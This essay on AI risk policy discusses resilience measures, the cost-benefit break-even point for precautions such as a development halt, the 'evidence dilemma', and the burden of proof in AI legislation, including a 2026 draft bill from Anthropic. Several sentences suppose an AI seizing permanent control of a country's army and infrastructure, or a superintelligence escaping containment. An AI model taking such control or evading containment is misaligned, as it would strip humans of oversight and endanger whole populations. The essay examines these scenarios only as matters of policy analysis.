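Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using forecasts of human extinction from AI in policy, recommend *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes several groups of "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents.

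A no-regret policy has a break-even probability of zero, because its other benefits exceed its cost. Suppose better cyber defences for hospitals cost $100 million and prevent $150 million of damage by ordinary criminals. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible should still support the defences, and someone who thinks it likely has a further reason to. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without an AI's help.

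They contrast this with restricting who can have powerful AI. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions mostly delay access, and a government that relied on restrictions would be poorly protected when they failed. They admit that governments have neglected resilience. It takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. RAND gives governments a more selfish reason to build resilience, arguing that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still gain more from it than the winner if it suffered fewer costly accidents.

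These policies are a good place to start, but they can't replace every other precaution. Resilience limits the damage after a shock and helps people recover, but even excellent hospital backups would make little difference if an AI took permanent control of a country's army and infrastructure. Someone who worries mainly about that scenario could support every policy on the list and still think most of the danger remained.

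Some precautions are expensive even when carefully designed. A long halt in AI development, for example, would be expensive if AI would have been safe without it. Suppose a halt costs $1 trillion and would halve the chance of a $50 trillion disaster. It would be worth its cost only if that chance was above 4% to begin with, so officials would have to judge whether it was. They could prepare for a halt at much lower cost, for instance by developing ways to check that other countries had stopped, but whether to begin one would still depend on the odds.

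Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some measures help in one future and do harm in another. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make a superintelligence easier to contain, but would concentrate power. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but could make a superintelligence impossible to control. They think governments should cautiously encourage open release for now and be ready to change course. That advice fits their view that superintelligence is a remote worry, but governments could regret it if that view is wrong, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

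### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may take precautions that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared for the danger or too late to prevent it.

One response is to gather evidence faster. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of a misaligned AI causing a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They therefore want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor AI failures, and judge every AI policy partly by how much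 people would learn from it.

That is good advice for someone on either side of the dispute, but the asteroid was an unusually easy case because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and therefore how long they could safely keep measuring. Nobody has such a date for AI, so a government that decides to wait for better evidence also has to decide when to stop waiting. If-then commitments are partly a way to make that decision in advance.

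### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers often settle the dilemma by deciding who carries the burden of proof, which determines the outcome when neither side can prove its case.

| Method | Likelihood | Severity | If there is little evidence either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | A band, from below 0.2% to above 25% | A score from 1 to 5 | Officials give a wide margin of uncertainty or leave the risk out |
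| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The company judges, and publishes its method |
| If-then commitment | No estimate of when the ability will arrive | Built into the choice of threshold | Work continues until a test finds the ability |
| Safety case | Low enough, by the developer's argument | Depends on the intended use | The model stays where it is |
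| Anthropic's draft bill | "Imminent" | "Catastrophic" | The company can release the model |

In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay those that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Four months later, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

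A government that knew as little as Lohn's second expert would lose that case, and the company could release the model. If the company instead had to prove to the same court that the model was safe, it would also lose and could not release it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" also brings back the question of how likely harm is, which if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, but the police know of nobody planning to try. An if-then commitment would require safeguards at once because the model has the ability. A judge, however, might reasonably find that the risk is real but not imminent. By the time someone was planning an attack, thousands of people might already have a copy of the model.

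There are good reasons to make a government prove its case. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan later added that this burden should be heavier when a rule is precautionary, when it restricts companies for harm that others would do, and when officials bypass normal lawmaking. A president who could block any model on suspicion could also use that power to punish a company for its politics, and having to persuade a judge helps protect against that.

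How much proof a court should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. If delaying a model costs $5 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $200 billion, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2.5%. Requiring more than 50% would be right only if the delay cost $100 billion. The developer holds most of the evidence, so a government that has to prove danger needs independent testers with proper access to the model.

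American courts already vary the standard in a similar way. Before a full trial, a judge can issue a temporary order after weighing how strong each side's case looks against the harm that couldn't be undone. An AI law could let officials hold back a model for 30 days on modest evidence, and require much stronger proof to hold it for longer. Testers could use those 30 days to gather the evidence that a court would need, though the company would lose a month of sales if the officials were wrong.
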